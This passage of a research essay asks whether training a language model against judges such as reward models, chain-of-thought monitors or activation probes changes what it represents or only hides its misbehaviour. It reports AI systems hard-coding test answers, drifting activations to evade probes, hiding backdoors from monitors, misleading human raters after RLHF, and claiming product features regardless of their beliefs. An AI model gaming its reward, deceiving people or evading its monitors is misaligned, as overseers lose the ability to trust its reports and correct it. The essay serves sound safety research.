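# Does training against a judge change what a model represents or only what it says?

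## What a judge can see and what training can change

Developers finish training a language model by scoring what it produces and adjusting it so that it produces high-scoring output more often. The judge is whatever does the scoring, which can be a person, a second language model, a program that runs tests, or a detector that reads the numbers the model computes internally. The model being trained is called the policy. Its scores can rise because it now computes something different, or because the same computation no longer leaves signs the judge objects to in the output or internal numbers it examines.

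Suppose a policy is learning to write programs, and a judge runs each program on a few test cases. The policy learns to hard-code the answers, so its programs recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs without computing them. The developer adds a second judge that subtracts points when it detects hard-coding, and after a while the penalties stop. The policy may now be solving the problems. It may instead still be hard-coding the answers but describing its programs as genuine solutions, with the judge relying on the description. Or the judge may rely on the policy's written reasoning or internal activity, which no longer shows the cheating although the programs are as bad as before. A developer who watches only the penalties cannot tell these cases apart.

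In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested a similar case. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open four-billion-parameter model, on programming problems in an environment where it could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. Without any penalty, every run on their standard problems ended in cheating. They then penalised whatever a detector flagged. In some runs the detector was a language model, and in others it read the trained model's internal activity. Both detectors were accurate before training began, but most runs still ended in cheating.

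### Answers, reasoning, activations and weights

A language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). A program draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. The policy π is the resulting probability distribution over texts, so π(y) is the probability of producing the text y. The network is a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations depend on the text, while the weights change only during training.

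Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why an observer can learn something from this text. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading models, information moves from lower layers to higher ones and can get back to the bottom only as a written token. A long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text. Shorter computations don't have to, so a chain of thought can be informative and still leave things out.

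In reinforcement learning, the policy makes several attempts at a task, the judge gives each attempt a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make higher-scoring attempts more probable. Wong and colleagues updated the weights 400 times, each time using sixteen attempts at each of sixteen problems. The procedure doesn't specify which internal computation should produce the higher-scoring attempts, and many different computations can earn the same reward.

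### What the judge reads

Judges differ in how much of this they have access to.

| What the judge reads | Usual form | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer | Unit tests, human raters, a reward model | How the policy arrived at the answer |
| The answer and the chain of thought | A second language model with instructions to look for misconduct | Computation that the policy never writes down |
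| The text, as a frozen copy of the policy processes it | A detector on the copy's activations | Changes in the policy's own activations since the copy |
| The policy's own activations | A detector on the policy as it trains | Whatever the detector never learned to read, or no longer reads |

A reward model, the usual stand-in for human raters, is a network with a score read off its last layer. One commenter on the post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* pointed out that this makes it basically a detector on activations. But the activations are the reward model's own, and the policy can influence them only by writing different text. The same is true of a frozen copy, an earlier version of the policy whose weights stay fixed. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses one to score machine-written practice tasks, on the grounds that the reward then depends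 only on the text and the copy, so the policy gains nothing by shifting its own activations.

Access to the policy's activations can let a judge answer questions that it couldn't answer from text alone. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though one of them had it. The researchers removed the chain of thought, which left transcripts of identical structure, and gave a detector the activations behind each denial. The detector's AUC was 99.5%, which means it would score the lie as more suspicious than the honest denial in 995 of 1,000 pairs.

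Legible text and a legible representation are therefore separate things. A written solution is legible when a reader of limited ability can easily tell whether it is correct. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the word a little differently, for how well the person who wrote the prompt can follow the reasoning. It separately scores coverage, which is whether the chain of thought contains all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. Reasoning in a language the user cannot read may score zero on legibility and full marks on coverage. A representation is a pattern in the activations that carries information and that the model uses. It is legible when a simple detector can recover that information. A policy could write a clear solution while computing it in a form no detector can decode. The two denials above show the reverse, because their text gives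 no useful evidence but the activations contain a clear signal.

### Probes and their limits

The simplest detector of this kind is a linear probe. It takes an activation h, which is a list of numbers, multiplies each number by a coefficient from a list w, and adds up the results and a constant b to get a score, w·h + b. Researchers fit w and b to examples with known labels, such as activations from honest and cheating programs. Other probes use a small neural network instead of the weighted sum.

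A probe's high accuracy on new examples shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A flexible probe may also learn to compute the property itself from unrelated signals. To check for this, researchers use a control task, in which they assign labels at random, fit the same kind of probe to them, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. If little remains, the probe's own learning explains its success on the real task. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that people often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent, but the probe may simply be too weak to find it.

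A probe can also learn a property that usually occurs with the one its makers wanted. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built three sets of examples in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it: the likelihood of the text, the belief of a character the model is playing, or compliance with an instruction. In one example, the model is told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the correct number appears in round brackets while a wrong number appears in square ones. A probe that has learned compliance instead of truth will rate the wrong answer as true. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests. This is a serious defect in a probe used as a judge, because training will target whatever the probe responds to, regardless of what it was meant to detect.

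### Two routes from a score to the weights

Let r(y) be the reward for a text y. If the judge reads the policy's activations, the reward depends on the text and also on the weights, because the same text produces different activations when the weights change. The expected reward is the sum of π(y) r(y) over all texts. Differentiating this product with respect to the weights gives two terms:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇log π(y)] + E[∇r(y)]

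Here ∇ is the direction of a small weight change that raises a quantity fastest, and E is the average over texts the policy writes. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) gives the general formula for losses that depend on a model's parameters both directly and through what it samples. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) gives the form of it for penalties that come from a probe.

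The first term treats each reward as a plain number and makes high-reward texts more probable. It doesn't need a derivative of the judge, so the judge can be a person or a test suite. The second term changes the activations so that the same text gets a better score. It exists only when the judge reads the policy's own activations and the training program differentiates through the judge, which means computing how each of the policy's weights affects the score. If engineers detach the score, so that the program treats it as a constant, the second term disappears.

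Suppose the policy can write only two programs, an honest one (H) and a cheating one (C), and both pass the tests. A probe gives H a cheating score of 0.1 and C a score of 0.9. The reward is 1 minus that score, so r(H) = 0.9 and r(C) = 0.1. At the start the policy writes C 60% of the time, so its expected reward is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42.

The first term moves probability from C to H. Every ten percentage points moved add 0.08 to the expected reward, which reaches 0.9 when the policy has given up C entirely. The second term can raise the expected reward by lowering the score that C receives, and every 0.1 off that score adds 0.06. When C scores 0.1, the same as H, the expected reward is again 0.9, but the policy still cheats 60% of the time.

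In a real network, both routes run through the same weights. An update from the first term alone changes the weights by some amount Δθ, which changes the probe's score for an unchanged text by roughly the product of Δθ and the gradient of that score. This product is zero only by coincidence. Detaching the score therefore removes the direct push on the activations, but they can still drift. The drift can also reinforce itself. If it happens to lower the score of a cheating text, that text counts as better in the next update, which makes it more probable.

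Wong and colleagues found such a drift in their probe runs, where no gradient passed through the probe. To separate the two routes, they ran the policy's responses through both the original and the trained model and compared the probe's scores. Because the text was the same, any difference had to come from the activations. At first the policy exploited mistakes the probe had made from the start. Later, when cheating was already the dominant behaviour, the activations changed too, and the score for the same text fell by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. This result comes from one small model, but it shows that training on a detached score can change the representation.

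### Four tests of internal change

The easiest test is to rerun the old probe, provided the text stays fixed. Fel and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5-9B on a puzzle in which the policy had to combine given numbers into an expression that reached a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target and told the policy not to open the file containing the exact number. A probe for forbidden file access supplied the penalty. They then passed a fixed set of transcripts from the original model through the policy at successive stages of training. When training differentiated through the probe, the probe's accuracy on these transcripts fell from 0.98 to 0.57, not far above guessing. In the variants without that gradient, it was still 0.87 to 0.90. Yet the policy had almost stopped opening the file in every variant, so a failing old probe does not prove that the bad behaviour continues. The old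 probe can also keep working after the representation has changed. When the same researchers trained Mistral-7B to give fewer harmful answers, with the reward computed on a frozen copy, the direction separating harmful from safe answers in the policy's activations turned by about 50 degrees, but the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to 0.84.

If the old probe fails, a developer can train a fresh one on the new activations. In the puzzle experiment, a fresh linear probe reached 0.97 to 0.98 at every stage, so the information had only changed form. When a fresh linear probe also fails, the information may survive in a form that a weighted sum cannot detect. Fel and colleagues showed this in an image model that classified birds, by applying an erasure method to the picture's background at one layer. A fresh linear probe at that layer had an AUC of 0.59, but a nonlinear one stayed above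 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. They grade a search by how much of the old probe it replaces: nothing, the direction, the type of probe, the layer, and finally the model that does the reading. The last kind of search judges the input or the output and gives little evidence of what is readable inside the policy. Training any fresh probe also requires labeled examples, and a developer who could reliably label the policy's cheating would have less need of a probe.

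Neither kind of probe reveals whether the policy uses what it represents. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications: it may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. To find out, one has to intervene on the activation and watch the behaviour. Amnesic probing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it, removes the part of an activation h that lies along the probe's direction w:

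h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

The network then carries on from h′. If the behaviour changes, it probably depended on the information in that direction. Activation patching instead copies the relevant part of the activation from one text into the processing of another, for instance from a cheating attempt into an honest one, to see whether the output turns towards cheating. Of the four tests, only these give evidence about whether the model uses the information, and they are easy to misread. Behaviour may stay the same even when the model does use the information, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere. Behaviour may also change because the intervention damaged something nearby, so a careful experiment also measures behaviours that ought to stay the same and compares the result with the effect of removing random directions. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) warns that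 steering, which adds a direction to the activations to push behaviour one way, may suppress the symptoms and leave the underlying computation unchanged.

The remaining test uses a detector that played no part in training. If this detector still flags outputs that the training judge passes, the policy has probably learned to exploit the judge. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence, since they may miss the same things. Wong and colleagues checked this with runs in which the training judge had lost 43% of its accuracy. Three other language models that had never scored the policy lost 30%, 33% and 34%. The estimates rest on three runs and have wide margins of error, but the policy had plainly found weaknesses that the other models shared with the training judge.

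People disagree about how much to rely on such detectors. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* argues that interpretability is many tools, and that training against one may leave others intact. A commenter replied that once training has targeted the internals and the bad behaviour is no longer visible, the obvious suspicion is that it remains hidden in the internals, and that developers will tend to assume it is gone until somebody shows otherwise. In the puzzle experiment, a fresh probe worked where the old one had failed, which supports the post. The results from the three untouched judges support the commenter. Detectors may also influence training even when their scores never enter a reward. Korbak and colleagues note that if developers use a monitor's findings to repair their training environments, they may select over successive runs for models whose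 reasoning gives the monitor less to find.

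## Why a judge's approval does not fix what the model represents

A judge's approval is not enough to determine what the policy computes, so a developer also needs tests for internal change. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on AI safety. Their example is an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond.

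An AI system runs the vault's machinery through sequences of actions often too complicated for a person to follow. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve the plan if the diamond seems safe. Some plans would swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and the resulting video would look just as good. But the predictor can predict that video correctly only if its computation takes the tampering into account. In that sense, the model has information about the tampering that the people watching lack.

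The natural remedy is to attach a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor's internal computation and train the reporter to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Developers would train it on simple situations in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that its answers stay honest in situations that people can't follow.

### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce at least two quite different reporters. One is the direct translator, which finds whatever in the predictor's internal state tracks the diamond and puts it into human terms. The other is the human simulator, which takes the video and the actions and works out what a person who saw them would believe. Training compares each reporter's answers with a person's labels, here for the question whether the diamond is in the room:

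| What happens | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera shows it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and the camera shows a perfect fake | Yes | No | Yes |

On cases like the first two, both reporters have zero loss, and a million more such cases would leave them tied. The case with the fake separates them, but its label is wrong. If one in a hundred training labels is wrong in this way, the human simulator matches every label and the direct translator matches only 99%, so training favours the simulator. If developers leave out every doubtful case, the two reporters tie again.

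A policy trained against a judge could learn the rule "don't hard-code the answers" or the rule "don't hard-code the answers where this judge would notice." Both rules earn the same reward on every program the judge assesses correctly, but the second earns more where the judge is wrong.

One way to break the tie is to find cases that fool an observer but for which somebody knows the truth. A person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera on purpose and label the result. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits one of them, and an observer who checks only three others sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the label wrong, but a better simulator that checks all one hundred gets it right. This simulator uses only human concepts, so it will miss an attack that depends on physics no human understands.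 Training can't correct this, because no human operator could have put such an attack into the data.

AI assistants might help people understand more and so label more cases. Christiano and colleagues object that training a network on raw data may acquire some kinds of knowledge with far fewer resources than anything resembling science. The predictor could then still contain knowledge missing from the best explanation people can practically obtain. They also consider having people adopt whatever model of the world best predicts the videos. That model might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond, in which case people could use it to label only the videos themselves.

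### Choosing between reporters by how they work

When two reporters have equal answer loss, that loss alone cannot determine which one training selects. Developers can add a penalty C on some feature of the reporter's computation and minimise the answer loss plus C. Training should then select the reporter with the lower penalty.

Complexity is a natural choice for C, but a human simulator becomes simpler than a translator once the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. The model of human reasoning stays the same size as the predictor grows, but the dictionary gets longer. If the predictor works with the positions of atoms, even "diamond" may need a long entry.

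Christiano and colleagues have more hope for a penalty on computing time. A translator can reuse most of the computation the predictor has already done, while a simulator has to draw its own inferences from the video. But the translator is faster only if the training questions require enough of this inference, and Christiano and colleagues couldn't show that any practical set of questions would.

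ARC also tried penalising a reporter for using the late stages of the predictor's computation. This should count against the simulator, because it depends on the predicted video, which the predictor computes last. In their counterexample, a robber first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and then decides whether to steal it. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out what will happen, so the penalty favours the simulator. ARC also invited outside proposals and reviewed them in *ELK prize results*. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator should have little use for that state. But a simulator could use it as a source of random numbers to pick one of the several stories that fit the video.

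ARC later looked for something easier than translation. On ordinary training data, the predicted sensor readings fit together because they reflect one real world, but after tampering, somebody has designed them to do so. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, ARC considers detecting when a reassuring prediction results from tampering, which would alert developers without a full account of what happened.

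All these counterexamples come from a worst-case method, under which a proposal fails if someone can describe one plausible situation where it doesn't work. They show that a reporter can match the judge's labels and still be dishonest, but not how often ordinary training would produce such a reporter. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious whether training would find an honest reporter or a dishonest one.

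### Selecting for thoughts that are harder to detect

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is much more pessimistic. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that training against a detector of misaligned thoughts selects partly for better thoughts and partly for misaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. The training procedure receives only the detector's score, and both kinds of thought improve that score.

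Two other points in his list support this one. The first is that developers can compute a loss only from what they observe, and in his view nobody has a general way to give a system a particular inner property or to verify that the property is there. The second is that human raters make predictable mistakes, so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the mistakes. This predictor is the human simulator again, but he makes the stronger claim that training will favour it.

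The word "partly" leaves the proportions open, though, and the practical advice depends on them, because training that mostly improves a model's thoughts and occasionally hides a bad one could be worth the risk. A small Bayesian model shows what proportions would make it worthwhile.

### A model of filtering

Suppose a developer doesn't know what kind of model a training run will produce. There is a 60% chance that the model will be aligned, meaning that it tries to do what its developers want, a 30% chance that it will be misaligned in a way the judge catches, and a 10% chance that it will be misaligned in a way the judge misses. These probabilities describe the developer's uncertainty about which kind of model training will produce, not how often one model gives good or bad answers.

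Now the developer trains against the judge until it no longer objects. If this only rules out the models that the judge would have caught, the other two possibilities keep their proportions:

P(misaligned and uncaught) = 0.10 / (0.60 + 0.10) ≈ 0.14

Pure filtering also raises the probability of an aligned model to 0.86 and lowers the total probability of misalignment from 0.40 to 0.14. But it makes hidden misalignment more likely. If hidden misalignment is what could lead to a catastrophe, pure filtering increases that risk.

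Training may do more than filter. A model that learns not to deceive in the cases the judge checks may become more honest elsewhere. To allow for this, let Q be the probability of an aligned model divided by the probability of a misaligned, uncaught one. The generalisation coefficient R is Q after training divided by Q without it. Pure filtering leaves Q at 0.60/0.10 = 6, so R = 1. In general Q becomes 6R, and the probability of uncaught misalignment becomes 1/(1 + 6R). This is no higher than the original 0.10 when

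R ≥ 1 + P(caught)/P(aligned) = 1 + 0.30/0.60 = 1.5

| What happens to the runs that the judge would have caught | R | Aligned | Misaligned and uncaught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All become misaligned and uncaught | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| They divide in the proportions of the other two groups | 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| All become aligned | 1.5 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All become aligned, and so do about half of the uncaught | 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

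The condition is hard to meet because even if training turned every detectably misaligned model into an aligned one, hidden misalignment would be just as common as before. To reduce it, training has to align models that the judge would never have caught.

The required R also rises with the share of runs that the judge catches. If that share is 0.60 and only 0.30 of runs are aligned, R has to be at least 3. A higher share calls for more caution because there are more separate runs that training could push from detectable into undetectable misalignment, even though the additional examples of misconduct also give the training more to work with. Many examples from a single model wouldn't have the same implication.

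The threshold of 1.5 applies if the developer would otherwise leave the model as it is. A developer could instead discard each model the judge catches and train another from scratch until one passes. That model would be aligned with probability 0.60/0.70, or 0.86, the same as with pure filtering. Training against the judge therefore reduces hidden misalignment, compared with discarding, whenever R is above 1.

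Matt MacDermott expects it to be far below 1. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025), he imagines a list of training ideas of which 90% produce misaligned models, and a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned ones fail. A tiny change to the weights is enough to turn a failing model into a passing one. If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, the model will probably make that tiny change, and the chance that it is aligned stays at about 10%. If the developer instead tests each finished model and discards the failures, Bayes' rule gives

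P(aligned given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as MacDermott admits, an intuition about what training would do. Discarding models is also expensive, because only 18% of models in the example pass, so a developer would need between five and six full training runs on average to get one that passes. The approach also depends on the ideas failing independently. One commenter expected that either many of them would work or almost none would, and in the second case trying more of them doesn't help. If 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to no more than 2%.

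Nobody has a good way to measure R. Developers could train a model against some judges and test it with others, but good test results might not extend to forms of misalignment that none of the judges measures.

### All training uses proxies

The filtering model treats training against a judge as optional. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) points out that developers have no direct measure of alignment, so they always train on some proxy for it, such as whether an answer looks good to a human rater or how closely it resembles good answers the model is trained to copy. Banning proxies would rule out nearly every current method, so the practical question is which ones to train on. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that very few things in an ordinary training objective have exactly zero correlation with alignment.

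*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that the results so far favour using proxies in training. It describes leading models as helpful, honest and harmless in most contexts, with important exceptions such as cheating on tests and overselling unfinished work. This is evidence, but it comes mostly from behaviour that somebody could check, where a model that only seems honest to its raters would behave like an honest one. The exceptions are also faults one would expect from training on what looks good.

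The alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that his objection applies to ordinary training too. He opposes even training on human ratings, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and leaves behind the problems that are hardest to notice. He would rather write the intended goal directly into the model's internals. That would require a far better understanding of those internals than anyone has, and the post's author considers this approach intractable.

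Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, raises a problem for developers who keep training a model after its release and use a fixed judge to keep it well behaved. If they optimise hard against the judge, the model will find ways to fool it. If they optimise gently, the other training may eventually move the model too far from its original good behaviour for gentle corrections to bring it back. The post's author replies that regular corrections might limit the drift, especially if they come from several judges.

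Different judges have different blind spots, so a policy can evade them all only through behaviour that every one of them misses. The post cites an Anthropic experiment that trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide backdoors (deliberate security flaws) in code. Against a monitor that read only the code, the model used its reasoning to design subtler backdoors. Against one that also read the reasoning, it used the reasoning to argue that the backdoor was harmless. Against both at once, reasoning no longer helped it insert backdoors unnoticed. The experiment shows that evading two judges together can be hard, but because the training rewarded backdoors throughout, it doesn't show that such pressure makes a model honest.

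Developers can repair the task that made cheating possible, or leave the suspect attempts out of training, instead of penalising the misconduct they find. The post also proposes to have a model describe the misconduct in general terms, derive a principle from the description, and train on answers that follow the principle. This is meant to teach the model what was wrong in cases the judge can't recognise, which a high R requires.

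The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, sees no principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought, because good behaviour in training is also only a proxy for good behaviour when the stakes are high. He thinks developers should keep at least one test and never train on it or anything similar. The post's author partly agrees but worries that a model may not learn to think well in high-stakes situations if nobody trains it on similar ones.

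*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) discusses Kokotajlo's rule and notes that it is hard to tell whether two measures are similar. They may miss the same misconduct, or training against one may make the other worse, as happened to the untouched language models in the experiment by Wong and colleagues. People disagree most strongly about whether a model's internal activity should be a proxy to train on or a test to hold back.

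### What should tip the balance

Neither side holds that training against a judge always produces evasion or always produces compliance, and some simple arithmetic shows what the outcome should depend on. Suppose a policy's honest attempts at a programming task succeed with probability s and earn 1 when they do. A cheating program always passes the tests and earns 1. The judge subtracts a penalty λ when it detects cheating, which happens to cheating programs with probability q and to honest ones, by mistake, with probability f. The expected rewards are s − λf for honest work and 1 − λq for cheating, so honest work pays better when

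λ(q − f) > 1 − s

Let s be 0.4 and f be 0.1. If the judge catches 90% of cheating programs, any penalty above 0.75 is enough. If the policy finds a disguise that the judge catches only 20% of the time, the penalty has to exceed 6. If the judge catches the disguise no more often than it accuses honest work, no penalty is large enough. Whether a penalty works therefore depends on the judge's accuracy on the best disguise the policy finds, which may be far below what developers measured before training. This would explain how the detectors used by Wong and colleagues could be accurate before training and still fail to prevent cheating. However, experiments with lie detectors have found that policies tend to become honest when the detector catches most lies and evasive when it catches few.

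The right-hand side of the condition measures how hard it is to comply. If the policy can solve 90% of the problems honestly, a penalty just above 1 is enough even against the disguise. Some demands are easy to meet. For example, a model under pressure not to make up facts can state what it knows and otherwise admit that it doesn't know. But if a task rewards only the behaviour that the judge is trying to detect, the policy can't score well honestly and can only learn to hide that behaviour.

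Where the judge can't tell two policies apart, the starting model and the training procedure determine which one training produces. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), list several motivations that could all earn a coding model the maximum reward. These include seeking the reward itself, seeking deployment in order to pursue some other goal later, and having a collection of habits that happen to fit the training tasks. If the reward has flaws, the motivation the developers intended will score lower than these. Training could still produce the intended motivation, because it starts from a model that has learned to imitate people and never optimises it perfectly. Mallen and Shlegeris think that many current models finish training without certain kinds of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never tried them.

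The amount of optimisation decides how much of the starting model survives. Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's text probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the starting one. If π₀ is the starting policy and β the weight of this cost, the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Suppose the starting policy writes fifty honest programs for every well-disguised cheating one. If both earn the same reward, the ratio stays at fifty to one for any β. If the judge scores the disguised ones slightly higher, by 0.05, the ratio falls to about eighteen to one at β = 0.05. With the same judge error at β = 0.01, which permits much more optimisation, there are about three disguised cheating programs for every honest one.

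A strong KL penalty therefore tends to preserve whatever honesty or dishonesty the model started with. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a seven-billion-parameter model that they had trained to cheat on programming tasks and hide the cheating in its chain of thought. They then rewarded it for reasoning that carried more information about the program that followed, without giving it any judge's verdicts. They also penalised changes in which programs followed from a given chain of thought, so that the model couldn't improve its score by inventing a private language.

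The policy could meet this objective by continuing to cheat but reasoning about it openly (revelation), or by changing both its reasoning and its behaviour (replacement). Anwar and colleagues argue that which is easier depends on what the starting model can already do and how readily training reaches each outcome. Both seem to have happened. Cheating fell from 86% of programs to 27%, and a monitor that read only the chain of thought caught 37% of the remaining cases, up from 1%.

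## What training on approved answers changes inside the model

The most common type of judge evaluates only the model's answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a reward model to predict those judgments, then train the model against the reward model. The reward model learns to reproduce the raters' mistakes, so it can reward answers that only look right to a hurried reader as well as answers that are right. Some researchers have measured how much approval diverges from correctness, and others have compared the model's internals before and after training.

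### Approval without correctness

Measuring the gap requires tasks where the researchers know the right answer but their raters may not find it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used programming problems and two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens. For the questions, they trained a version of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, to pick an answer and argue for it. One run used a reward model fitted to people's ratings of such arguments. Another used a reward model fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, they had too few human ratings to fit a reward model. Their raters mostly checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so they designed the judge to reward a program that passed the two easiest of the problem's tests, out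 of an average of 34.

Then 35 people assessed the answers and ten students assessed the programs, without knowing whether each came from the model before or after training. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and they earned more for correct assessments.

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
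| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. The last row covers only tasks that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of tasks can't explain the rise. In the first column, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't put in less effort.

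Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. These models gave more correct answers, and when they were wrong they misled the raters far less often. This suggests that flaws in the judge caused the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general. The trained model's incorrect programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow than the original model's. Nothing in the reward favoured readable code.

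These results don't show whether the trained model contained any sign that its answer was wrong. Wen and colleagues looked for one with a type of probe that had detected flawed programs from a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write such programs whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt. The probe's AUC was 99.3% on the sleeper agent, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained for approval. That model may have represented its errors in a form the probe couldn't read, or it may not have worked out that its programs were wrong, in which case it misled people without withholding anything it knew. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations because it measured only whether the programs were correct, not whether the model believed they were.

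### Claims that come loose from beliefs

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to provide that measure in *Machine Bullshit*. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech made without regard for whether it is true. In their main experiment, the model is an assistant in a virtual shop. It has a table of product features, while the customer sees only prices. The researchers made three versions of each of 1,200 scenarios. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, showed that it didn't, or left the entry blank. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction, and used a second language model to classify what the assistant had claimed.

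After training, the assistant said in most cases that the product had the feature, whatever the table contained. The share of answers making this claim rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the product lacked the feature, from 20.9% to 84.5% when the table was blank, and from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product had the feature. More than 80% of the assistant's answers now got the top satisfaction rating.

To estimate belief, Liang and colleagues put the same matter to the model as a multiple-choice question and took the probability of the "true" option as its belief p. They coded the claim y as 1 if the model asserted the statement and 0 if it denied it. The Bullshit Index then measures how little the claims depend on the beliefs:

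BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model's beliefs about four statements are 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and third and denies the others, r is 0.14 and the index is 0.86. A model that lied every time would have an r of −0.99 and also an index of 0.01, because its claims would depend on its beliefs. After RLHF the index rose by 0.285. The multiple-choice answers changed much less than the claims did, and Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly become less committed to reporting the truth rather than less able to recognize it.

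The result is strong evidence that information that determines the model's answers in one format no longer determines them in another. But the measure of belief is also an output, in a format that the training didn't reward, so it doesn't show which activations were present while the model was persuading a customer. A judge that checked for false statements would also miss part of the harm. The researchers used the choices people made after talking to the assistant to estimate how much each kind of misleading language harmed them. The estimated harm from true but misleading statements nearly doubled after training, from 0.49 to 0.89 on their scale, while the harm from unsupported claims stayed about the same.

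Such a large shift in behaviour needn't involve any new ability. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the size of the shift for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, which reweights the starting policy's answers by w(y) = exp(r(y)/β). Let g(y) be 1 if an answer overclaims and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g under the trained policy is E[g·w]/E[w], with both averages taken over the starting policy's answers. Subtracting the original average gives

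change in g = Cov(g, w) / E[w]

Overclaiming becomes more common exactly when it correlates with higher weights among the answers the starting model already gives. In the shop, the rate of false yeses rose from 11.8% to 67.9%, which is about a sixteenfold increase in the odds. At β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.28 for the false yes would be enough to produce that increase. But the formula describes only the probabilities of answers, and many different changes to the network could produce the same probabilities.

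### Three things that can happen to a concept

Suppose a model represents whether a text is toxic, and after training it stops writing toxic text. Training may have erased the concept, so that the activations no longer carry the information. It may have kept the concept but disconnected it from the output, so that it no longer leads to toxic text. Or it may have added something new, such as a feature for "I should refuse this", that overrides the older mechanism. One training run can have all three effects, on different concepts or on different parts of the same one.

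Each change should leave its own traces:

| Change | A fresh probe on the trained model | An attempt to restore the old behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | Finds nothing at any layer | Takes as much training as teaching a model that never had it |
| Kept but disconnected | Still finds the concept | Works after a small edit or a little training |
| Newly built | Finds a concept that the original model lacked | Works when researchers remove the new feature |

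Erasure is the hardest to establish, because a search may fail only because it used the wrong tool, as happened with the linear probe on the bird classifier.

### Toxicity in GPT-2

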